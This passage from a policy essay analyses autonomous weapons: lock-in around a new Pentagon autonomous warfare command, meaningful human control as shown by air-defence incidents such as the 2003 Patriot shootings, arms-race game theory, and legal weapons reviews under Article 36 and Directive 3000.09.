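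The career fields may prove harder to undo than the headquarters. A soldier who trains in robotics at twenty may serve for another twenty years, and will need instructors, schools and a path to promotion. Like David's typists, these people will have invested in skills that lose much of their value if the system changes, and they will also advise future ministers on whether to change it.

Military headquarters can be closed, but closing one would not necessarily end the practice it was set up to promote. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command, another four-star headquarters, in 2011. It dissolved Space Command in 2002 and revived it in 2019, and Strategic Command did its work in between. Project Maven has continued through several moves between Pentagon offices. Johansen and Kruck accept that path dependence is weaker in a field as young as military AI, where fewer people have an interest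 in keeping things as they are. The new command and its career fields would give more people that interest.

So far the command meets only the first part of the evidence test, that a real alternative exists, since the services already run their own autonomy programmes and could continue them. Because the command does not exist yet, nobody can know whether it will become more useful with experience or measure the cost of closing it.

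The command's legal basis will affect how hard it is to close. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would create such a command, but Congress has not passed it. If Congress writes the command into law, closing it will take another law. The November memo also provides for the possibility that Congress does not act. Hegseth could then delegate powers he already has, and a later secretary could take them back without anyone's approval. Congress's best opportunity to attach conditions is before October 2027, while few careers depend on the command.

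## How weapons already in service set the standard of human control

An armed force may keep a system it could afford to replace because nobody there thinks the way it works needs justifying. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) argue that such acceptance has already shaped the rules for autonomous weapons. While diplomats debate how much human control is enough, armed forces settle the question by how they design, test, train with and use their weapons. Bode and Huelss call this silent norm-making.

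Bode and Huelss define a norm as a shared view of what is appropriate. Some norms concern what is right, such as the duty to spare civilians. Others, which they call procedural, concern what works inside an organisation. For example, a crew might let a gun fire by itself because that is faster, instructors might then teach the method, and the next buyer might write it into a contract. Bode and Huelss think that a practice adopted for efficiency can in this way become the standard for what is legitimate. They point to armed drones, whose availability seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. They also reject technological determinism, because people make each of these choices, even if nobody decides the overall outcome.

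### A phrase without an agreed meaning

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the protocol's rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with moving human control to the centre of the debate. The group wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks. It deliberately left the phrase open to give governments something to negotiate, but it held that, at a minimum, control requires more than pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation.

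Governments have not agreed on much beyond that. Some prefer other words, such as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive on autonomy in weapons. In 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC, and separately the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, divided control into similar elements: limits built into the weapon, limits on where and how long it operates, and a person who understands it and can stop it. Neither publication ranked these elements, which matters because a gun that fires only at missiles from a ship at sea is tightly limited even if its operator has no time to think.

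Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, would give most weight to the person using the weapon at the moment of use. In their view, that person needs to know how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, now prefers the term "human agency" because "control" directs attention to the last step before firing and suggests that influence runs only from the person to the machine.

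### From controller to supervisor

Air defence is the best test of the claim because it has the longest record. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies looked for a faster defence. The American Phalanx, a close-in gun of the kind described at the start, entered service around 1980. By 2017 its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty states.

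Larger air defence systems follow much the same steps as the ship's gun and also rank threats. Most have a manual mode in which an operator authorises each launch. Bode and Watts adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey to describe the difference between modes, but the examples in the table are not theirs.

| What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Considers a specific target before attacking | Carries out the attack | A pilot steering a drone by video |
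| Chooses from a list | Proposes targets | An analyst using a ranked list |
| Approves or refuses one target | Selects the target | A Patriot crew that must approve each launch |
| Has a short time to veto | Selects the target and fires unless stopped | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Nothing after activation | Selects and attacks | The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian analysis is right |

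A requirement that an operator approve an attack can become, in practice, only a chance to veto it, even if the formal rules stay the same. Several close-in weapon systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing. An operator who has to approve an attack in that time, from the machine's own display, has little to go on except the machine's recommendation.

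### What the air defence study found

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated: 11 close-in systems, 11 that defend an area and 6 built against ballistic missiles. For each they recorded the automated functions, the upgrades over time and, where they could, the response time and the number of targets the system can track at once. They then examined five cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that operators had moved from controlling the systems to supervising them, which is a smaller but harder job. After hours with nothing to do, an operator must judge in seconds a decision process they no longer take part in.

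The catalogue is good evidence of what the systems can do, though much of it comes from manufacturers' publicity. It is weaker evidence of what crews do, because armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret. The cases studied are failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works.

Not all five failures can be attributed to automation. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The nearby frigate Sides, which had no Aegis, received the same radar data and held its fire. Iranian operators were probably using manual mode when they shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and nobody has established which mode the launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was in. These cases show how badly people under stress can read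 a complex display, which is a different problem from handing the decision to a machine.

SIPRI's 2017 dataset, compiled by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, has 381 entries, including 56 air defence systems, and identifies 89 states that operate air defences. Bode and Huelss write in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, that at least 154 weapon systems then in use had autonomous functions that supported targeting. That figure includes systems that only track or rank targets, so it is not a count of autonomous weapons. It also predates the war in Ukraine and does not show how many are in use now. It does show that these functions were already widely used when the formal Geneva talks had barely begun.

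### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The strongest evidence comes from the Patriot, an American missile system designed to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to stop ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between those incidents, a battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot responded by firing on the battery.

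The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but received no reply. The British defence ministry found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons would have been safer. It also named the Tornado's own identification equipment as a factor. The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than the crew of a close-in gun, but had no way to check the classification, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

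The Army had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the ministry's words. It had also cut their training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when officials credited the automatic mode with great success. A congressional report later estimated that Patriots had destroyed under 9 per cent of Iraqi Scud missiles, against official claims of 40 to 79 per cent. The officer who made the decision on the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

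The two shootings made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate, but a hypothetical example shows how a fairly accurate classifier can produce such a result. Suppose nine Iraqi missiles and 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery, and the software catches every missile but misclassifies one friendly flight in 5,000. It will raise 11 alarms, two of them for friendly aircraft. A crew that trusts the software because it is almost always right about aircraft will still be wrong in nearly one engagement in five.

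The weaknesses were already known. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley concluded from long experience with the system that crews had few points at which they could influence an engagement. The Army knew that supervision was weak and carried on until aircraft were shot down, which is what Bode and Huelss mean by a silent norm.

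### Should a treaty exempt existing defences?

Few navies would accept a treaty requiring human control over every attack unless it made some exemption for existing defensive systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave a reason for leniency in 2020, when it wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control because they operate under tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them.

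These are conditions of use, and an exemption for a category of weapon would not preserve them. The Patriot is a defensive system too, and it killed allied airmen. Russia's state arms exporter advertises an upgraded version of the AK-630M, a close-in naval gun, as able to fire at enemy troops on the shore. An exemption for "existing" weapons would not preserve the conditions either, because manufacturers change a weapon's software and keep its name. New algorithms reportedly let the Goalkeeper detect targets and switch between them faster. CSIS's *Patriot* reports that newer versions of that system can also engage cruise missiles and loitering munitions, and that 18 countries operate it.

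An exemption that spelled out the conditions of use would work better. A ship's gun that fires only at objects moving like missiles would qualify, since almost nothing civilian moves that way. A Patriot in automatic mode against aircraft would not qualify wherever friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, but the same battery might if it fired only at ballistic missiles. The exemption could therefore cover one mode of a weapon and not another. Such conditions can still fail in practice. The Aegis cruiser Vincennes had a long-range radar meant to give its crew time, but it lost that advantage by fighting close to an airport.

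If a treaty permits Phalanx on the grounds that a six-second veto counts as human control, the maker of a new attack drone can offer the same veto and claim to comply. Makers already adjust how they describe their weapons. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having autonomous and manual modes. After UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack without an operator, STM stressed that an operator performs every mission. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that loitering munitions and decision-support systems repeat the pattern of older weapons, in which a person remains formally involved but is less and less able to judge.

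A treaty could treat close-in guns such as Phalanx as an exception to the standard of human control rather than a model for it. It would state that nobody controls each shot, and allow the guns only because their targets are so narrow. Governments have so far preferred vaguer language. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that even with Phalanx a person must authorise the release of weapons, but in automatic mode that can only mean switching the mode on.

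### Is it really a norm?

Practice creates customary international law only when it is general and states accept it as law, and Bode and Huelss say that air defence practice does not meet this test. They argue that a standard can influence law without being law, because someone has to decide what vague legal words require. Since 1987, American law has allowed systems that defend against ballistic missiles to use lethal force only after "an affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley thinks that a "warm body" at the console has been enough to satisfy it. This is one expert's reading of one national law, but it shows how practice can deprive a rule of its force even when legislators wrote it deliberately. Legislators could restore that force by defining the phrase.

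By January 2021, thirty states had called for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, but these calls concerned future weapons rather than those already in service. Bode and Huelss point out that states using older automated systems kept them out of the Geneva talks by labelling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy" systems, and that neither the Patriot nor Russia's S-400 drew complaints about human control. When the United States punished Türkiye for buying the S-400, it did so because it feared that the system would gather intelligence on the F-35 fighter. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged the British government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in wide use.

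Governments may be silent because they accept weak control, because they see nothing wrong with shooting down missiles, or because they want the same weapons for themselves. Only the first reason fully supports the claim of a new norm. The revised Geneva wording depends on what a system can do, so it could also bring older weapons into the discussion unless states exempt them.

Militaries have also shown restraint in practice, and the argument that practice silently sets norms is weakest here. After the 2003 shootings, the Army required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing, although Hawley complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave too little time. The Navy spent seven years studying the Vincennes disaster and redesigned the Aegis displays. An upgrade to the French Crotale gave operators an infrared camera so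 that they could see whether a radar contact was a warplane or a toy drone. Bode and Watts answer that training changed little and automation kept increasing. They describe the trend fairly, but the Army gave up speed in wartime to protect allied aircraft, so it had plainly not accepted every loss of control. However, it acted after its own side had suffered, and harm to civilians on the ground may not prompt the same correction.

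### A standard is not a cost

Lock-in keeps a system in place because leaving it is too expensive. The standard of human control that Bode and Huelss describe persists for a different reason. A commander can forbid automatic mode by order, without new equipment, but must then accept a greater risk from fast missiles. A stricter rule still looks unreasonable because weapons in dozens of navies would fail it. Money does not remove that obstacle, but an open argument about the rule might.

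Accepted standards of human control and switching costs can reinforce each other. Once the Army had accepted monitoring as the main role of Patriot crews and trained them for it, returning to manual control would have required new training and more experienced operators.

Bode thinks policymakers can still replace this standard, which nobody chose deliberately, and would start by stating what each person in the process is there to do. If an operator's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, six seconds is too short, and the weapon should run in a different mode or against a narrower range of targets. If the job is to take responsibility for switching the weapon on, the six seconds hardly matter, and scrutiny should fall on whoever decides when and where to switch it on.

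## Rivalry as a separate constraint

A state may keep an autonomous weapon because a rival has one or may soon have one. Ministers often say this pressure leaves them no choice, and they say the same about lock-in. But lock-in comes from what a state has already bought and trained for, whereas pressure from rivals comes from what other states do now and can constrain a state that has bought nothing.

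Two hypothetical cases help to distinguish rivalry from switching costs. If a state would keep its autonomous weapons even after every rival scrapped theirs, rivalry is not the main reason it has them. If it would keep them even when replacing them cost nothing, switching costs are not the main reason either. A state would probably keep its navy's close-in guns in both cases.

Rivalry and switching costs also need different remedies. A government can lower its own switching costs, and the Pentagon removed Claude without consulting any rival. But paying to retrain analysts does not reduce a government's fear of another state. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) set out what can reduce that fear. States are more likely to hold back together if they gain more by doing so, gain less from cheating, lose less when cheated, or have better reason to expect restraint from each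 other.

### Two invented games

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to field weapons that select their own targets. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the state that gets it.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One fields alone | 4 for that state, 1 for the other | 3 for that state, 1 for the other |
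| Both field | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by fielding an automated system whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by fielding and 3 by holding back. If the rival fields, the state gets 2 by fielding and 1 by holding back. Both states therefore field and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state gains by breaking its own.

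In the assurance game, a state prefers joint restraint even to being the only one armed, so it fields only out of fear that its rival will. Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 4, fielding alone at 3, joint fielding at 2 and restraining alone at 1, and let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and fielding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice if p exceeds one half.

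Both games can end with every state armed and every government claiming it had no choice, so we can't tell from an arms race which game the states are in. That depends on whether a government would still field the weapons if it were sure its rival would not.

Jervis adds that the prisoner's dilemma changes when the same rivals face it repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until the other fields automated systems, and then fields its own for good. If d is the chance that each round is followed by another, steady restraint yields an average total of 3/(1 − d), and breaking the arrangement yields 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is better if d is above one half. But the threat of permanent fielding works only if each state can see what the other has done.

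### When past purchases add to the fear

Suppose both states in the assurance game already own autonomous weapons, so each avoids a switching cost k by keeping them. Fielding is then worth 2 + p + k, and restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds (1 + k)/2.

| Saving from keeping the weapons (k) | Chance of the rival's restraint that makes restraint pay | Would both gain from an agreement they could enforce? |
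|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | above 0.75 | Yes |
| 1 | no chance is enough | Yes |
| 1.5 | no chance is enough | Yes, narrowly (4 each against 3.5) |
| 2.5 | no chance is enough | No (4 each against 4.5) |

A government that saw a 60 per cent chance of its rival showing restraint would restrain itself if it owned no such systems, but would field them if it had already equipped its brigades and k were 0.5. If k is between 1 and 2, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that once wanted joint restraint can therefore buy so many systems that neither will restrain itself unless something enforces the bargain.

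One state's lock-in can also spread to its rival. If state A has a k above 1, it will field automated systems regardless of what B does. B can work this out, so it puts the chance of A's restraint at zero and fields them too, even if it owns nothing that is expensive to replace.

By the same arithmetic, a state can strengthen its case for restraint without its rival's agreement. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice once k falls below 0.2. A ministry might get k that low by buying drones whose guidance it can cheaply replace with a pilot's controls. Better defences also help. If they raise the score of a state that restrains alone from 1 to 1.5, the chance it needs at a k of 0.5 falls from 75 to about 67 per cent.

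### What the major powers want

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game simplify a great deal. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of degree, so a state can field a little of it or a lot. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) objects more broadly that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The games are still useful for sorting governments' reasons for automating. A reason that would still apply if the rival held back points to the prisoner's dilemma, and one that would no longer apply points to the assurance game.

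The United States gives reasons of both kinds. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor it, according to the Bloomberg story in NDTV. The Pentagon warns that completely autonomous systems may become necessary, but only in response to what others do, which fits the assurance game. It also writes that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that commanders must not rely on it too heavily without human oversight. An organisation eager to field such weapons regardless of its rivals would have little reason to stress these concerns.

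Yet the doctrine also describes AI as necessary to maintain the joint force's advantage, and a state that wants an advantage would still want it if its rivals stopped. The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January, goes further by aiming for "dominance". Hegseth writes in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that AI does something other than what its users intend. Rivalry on these terms looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

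The strategy may also raise k. Hegseth ordered a funding review for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI, which would leave units with fewer chances to practise older methods. But he also told programme managers to insist on modular designs so that other companies can replace components. That makes it easier to change suppliers, though not to abandon the technique.

Since then the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon can therefore tighten or loosen the rules as its view of its rivals changes.

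China's position is harder to interpret. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) explains that China supports a ban only on weapons that meet all of five conditions. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. Meanwhile, China has developed loitering munitions that can reportedly find targets themselves. But Chinese diplomats also say they fear that more advanced states will use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". This is a fear of being the only state to hold back, so China might accept wider limits if it expected the United States to keep them.

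Russia comes closest to the prisoner's dilemma. It opposes any new binding rules and wants each state to decide for itself what forms human control should take. Bode and colleagues attribute this to Russia's wish to modernise its forces with as little regulation as possible and to its leaders' view of the country as a great power. Neither motive would disappear if other states held back. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

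Israel has joined Russia and the United States in voting against a UN resolution on these weapons. One likely reason is that some of its main enemies are armed groups, such as Hamas and Hezbollah, which would not be parties to a treaty. Israel would have little reason to expect restraint in return for its own, so it would field the weapons in both games.

Ukraine faces the same problem with a state. It had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to cheap drones, which now account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Jamming then pushed both sides towards onboard guidance. Russia already uses such weapons, so the chance that it will show restraint is close to zero, and fielding them is the better choice in either game. Ukraine's conduct therefore shows how strong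 the pressure is in wartime, but not whether countries at peace would prefer joint restraint.

One direct sign that rivals sometimes prefer mutual restraint is that the United States and China both pledged in 2024 to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is not binding, and it may have been easy to make because neither side wanted a machine to decide. But that preference is what defines an assurance game, so rivals can be in one game over nuclear launch and in another over drones. Analysts can easily miss this. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents a defence minister's choice about autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which is an assurance game. The scenario's writer chooses the scores, so they are not evidence of what real ministers want.

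### The advantage of fielding first

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that the state that fields a weapon alone does best, but it may not if the weapon fails. Russia tested an armed robot vehicle in Syria in 2018 that lost its signal and missed its targets. American Patriot batteries, which were not new, shot down allied aircraft in 2003. If failures of this kind cut the score for fielding alone from 4 to 2.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and restraint is the better choice whenever the rival is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint.

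An early lead may not last either. Hegseth named the project setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France later won the war.

Escalation is a further risk. Two automated forces might respond to each other's errors before anyone could explain them. A 2026 King's College London study, cited by the peace research website Vision of Humanity, simulated 21 nuclear crises. Nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of them, and threats of strategic nuclear use in 76 per cent. This is weak evidence about drones, since a simulation puts no real cities at risk and guidance software does not make strategy. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a commentary for Australia's Lowy Institute, raises the more general concern that deterrence still depends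 on people's ability to imagine what comes next. If a force reacts faster than its commanders can think, they may lose control of the crisis even if they win an engagement.

Speed is a good reason to automate a ship's defence against missiles, but a much weaker reason to let a drone choose targets in a town.

### Claims about rivals

A government's view of the game also depends on what it believes about its rivals, and those beliefs are often untested. After Chinese drones that can fly alongside fighter jets appeared in a Beijing parade in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed companies to speed up. Anduril began producing a similar aircraft three months early. A parade shows what a country has built, which may differ from what works in combat. In his January strategy, Hegseth asserts that the United States leads its adversaries in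 integrating AI. Both claims could be true, because they concern different things, but officials used both as reasons to go faster.

Many Chinese analysts had earlier reached the opposite conclusion from the Pentagon's. After the 1991 Gulf War and the American drone campaigns that followed the September 2001 attacks, they regarded the United States as the leader in this technology. Two states that each believe they are behind can race even if neither wants to dominate. Jervis calls the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

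Russia's case shows how wrong a state can be about a rival's military AI. Russia had advertised its progress for years, but Bode and colleagues report that its forces made little use of such systems early in the invasion of Ukraine and handled ordinary drones badly. An opponent that had built weapons to match Russia's 2021 claims would have been responding to an exaggerated threat. Russia has improved since then, so the error would not have lasted, but a few years can matter a great deal to a state deciding whether it can safely wait.

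Officials may also fail to consider joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and recommended building, but left out the case in which neither did. The security writer Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, finds a similar gap in Hegseth's strategy, which takes the race for granted and offers no argument for it. The published strategy names no rival country. A classified annex may name one, but the public and most legislators cannot check.

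### Does a state that abstains alone lose?

The first half of the fourth premise is largely right for a state under attack. Ukraine could not give up armed drones while Russia kept them, though its cable-guided drones show that it could do without some autonomy.

The premise that states must match their rivals is much weaker for a large state at peace. Jervis argues that states able to survive being cheated need not match every rival weapon in advance, because they can wait to see what the other side does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would mean catastrophe. The opponents' reasoning applies better to autonomous drones than to hydrogen bombs, because no single drone can destroy a city and civilian companies keep improving many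 drone parts.

Hegseth's account of the war in Ukraine supports waiting more than he may intend. He said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A state can build that ability with factories, trained engineers and tested designs without fielding weapons that choose their own targets. But combat data takes time to collect, and rivals may mistake the preparation for the weapon itself.

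The risk a state takes by abstaining alone depends on how exposed it is, how quickly it could catch up and whether the weapon works. That risk is enough to explain why few major powers will abstain first. Joint restraint is still possible if each state has good enough reason to believe that the other will abstain, because in the assurance game states that lose by abstaining alone do best by abstaining together.

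## What policymakers and legal advisers still decide

A government that feels compelled to match its rivals' weapons still decides which ones to buy and what its forces may do with them. It makes these decisions in stages, and each stage leaves fewer options for the next. The table shows these stages for a drone with target-recognition software, from the first research grant to a single attack. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom soldiers may use force, can be stricter than the law but not looser.

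| Decision | Who makes it | What earlier steps have fixed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Ministers, legislators, research agencies | The methods that civilian industry already offers | Which military uses get money, and how much goes to testing |
| Military requirement | Officers and ministry officials | The technology within reach | The drone's task, its classes of target, the operator's time to decide |
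| Contract | Procurement officials and their lawyers | The task and the performance required | The supplier, the terms of use, access to code and test results |
| Legal weapons review | Military or ministry lawyers | Sensors, training data, the operator's screen | Approval, refusal, or approval with conditions |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders and their legal advisers, sometimes ministers | What the drone can do and the reviewers' conditions | Permitted targets, area, duration, whose approval an attack needs |
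| Single attack | The commander and the operator | All of the above | Whether to launch, when, and when to call it off |

Real programmes often skip a stage. If a start-up has already built a drone with private money, the ministry may write its requirement around that product, leaving the company's choices in place of ones officials would otherwise have made. Early decisions are the easiest to change. An official can give operators ten more seconds to decide by editing a requirement. After delivery, the same change may require new software and retrained crews.

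In the United States, a small Pentagon office now influences the first three stages. In September 2026 Hegseth told it to recommend how the services should divide their money for autonomous systems and to test a new way of buying them, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services keep most of the funds and sign most of the contracts.

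An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that officials do not always use the early stages well. The office surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody plans to monitor a system, lawyers who later review an update will have little evidence of how the previous version behaved.

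### What a legal weapons review requires

The legal weapons review is usually the first stage at which a lawyer can block a weapon. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer looks first for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then applies the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that soldiers cannot direct at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer must also ask whether a commander could use it and still obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

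Because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I refers to weapons prohibited in "some" circumstances, a legal reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. A drone might be lawful in an empty desert but not in a city, and the reviewer can write that limit into the approval. However, the article does not oblige a state to publish its findings, and no international body checks them.

Few states are known to carry out legal reviews of new weapons. The ICRC reported in 2006 that nine had confirmed having a procedure, and the legal scholar Jevglevskaja later counted at least twenty in *International Law and Weapons Review*. Two of these, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the protocol, so the list covers only 18 of its 174 parties, about one in ten. Some states are listed based on their governments' own assurances, such as Russia's statement at the Geneva talks that it complies with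 Article 36.

States approach weapons reviews differently. Denmark is bound by Article 36 and published its review regulation in 2018, so outsiders can at least see which steps its officials are supposed to follow at every stage from study to adoption. Israel has no treaty duty to conduct reviews but does so, and it first explained its approach publicly in 2016.

China is a party, but both it and Brazil have doubted that reviews are much use for autonomous weapons. In 2016 some delegations in Geneva argued that national reviews have limited value without common international standards. Two states could indeed test the same drone against different standards and reach opposite conclusions. But a state can also use this argument as an excuse not to review its weapons.

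The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol. It reviews weapons under Pentagon rules that date from 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. A defence secretary could therefore weaken these reviews without leaving any treaty, although the United States would still have to follow the rules of war that the reviews apply.

### Why software strains the review

Article 36 was written for weapons that change little after a lawyer has reviewed them. But a supplier might update a drone's recognition software every two weeks. If each review took a lawyer ten working days, reviewing a year's 26 updates to that one drone would take 260 working days, more than a lawyer works in a year.

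Most updates are minor, so a sensible procedure sends only important ones back to the lawyers. But minor changes add up. Suppose the software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones, and the rules exempt any update that raises this rate by no more than a tenth of its current value. Ten exempt updates in a row could raise the rate to about 2.6 per cent without any review. The ministry can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that lawyers approved, rather than with the version before it.

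A system that keeps learning in service is harder to review, because the software soon changes and the lawyers' test results no longer apply to it. Engineers usually train recognition software before deployment and send out a fixed version, so a ministry can largely avoid the problem by forbidding learning in the field.

Better records would also help. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has required software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any change AI makes to a safety-critical function. These rules cover how programmers write software and do not themselves require a legal review, but the records give a reviewer something to examine.

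It is unclear whether Article 36 applies to decision-support systems. Software that ranks targets does not itself destroy anything, so a ministry can classify it as an information tool and skip the review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Even without a new definition, a lawyer could argue that the routine use of ranked target lists is a new "method of warfare", which Article 36 already covers.

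### The American rules on autonomy

The Pentagon has a second, internal check for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 original in January of that year. Designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. If its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings later change substantially, it needs approval again.

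CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", although it is often taken for a ban. The senior review does not apply to cyber weapons, weapons whose operator chooses the targets, or supervised defences of bases and ships. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process for urgent military need, but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waiver and the ambiguous terms, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA.

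It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained the services. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it, which could mean the services were cautious or that they designed their weapons to fall just outside the definition. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular system.

The central phrase, "appropriate human judgment", is deliberately vague. American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level of human judgment varies with the circumstances, as Tan recounts. Officials still rely on the phrase. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

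President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, warned in June that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) also asked whether adversaries might provoke such accidents to make allies close their bases and airspace to American forces. That possibility gives even a government that cares only about military advantage a reason to keep strict tests.

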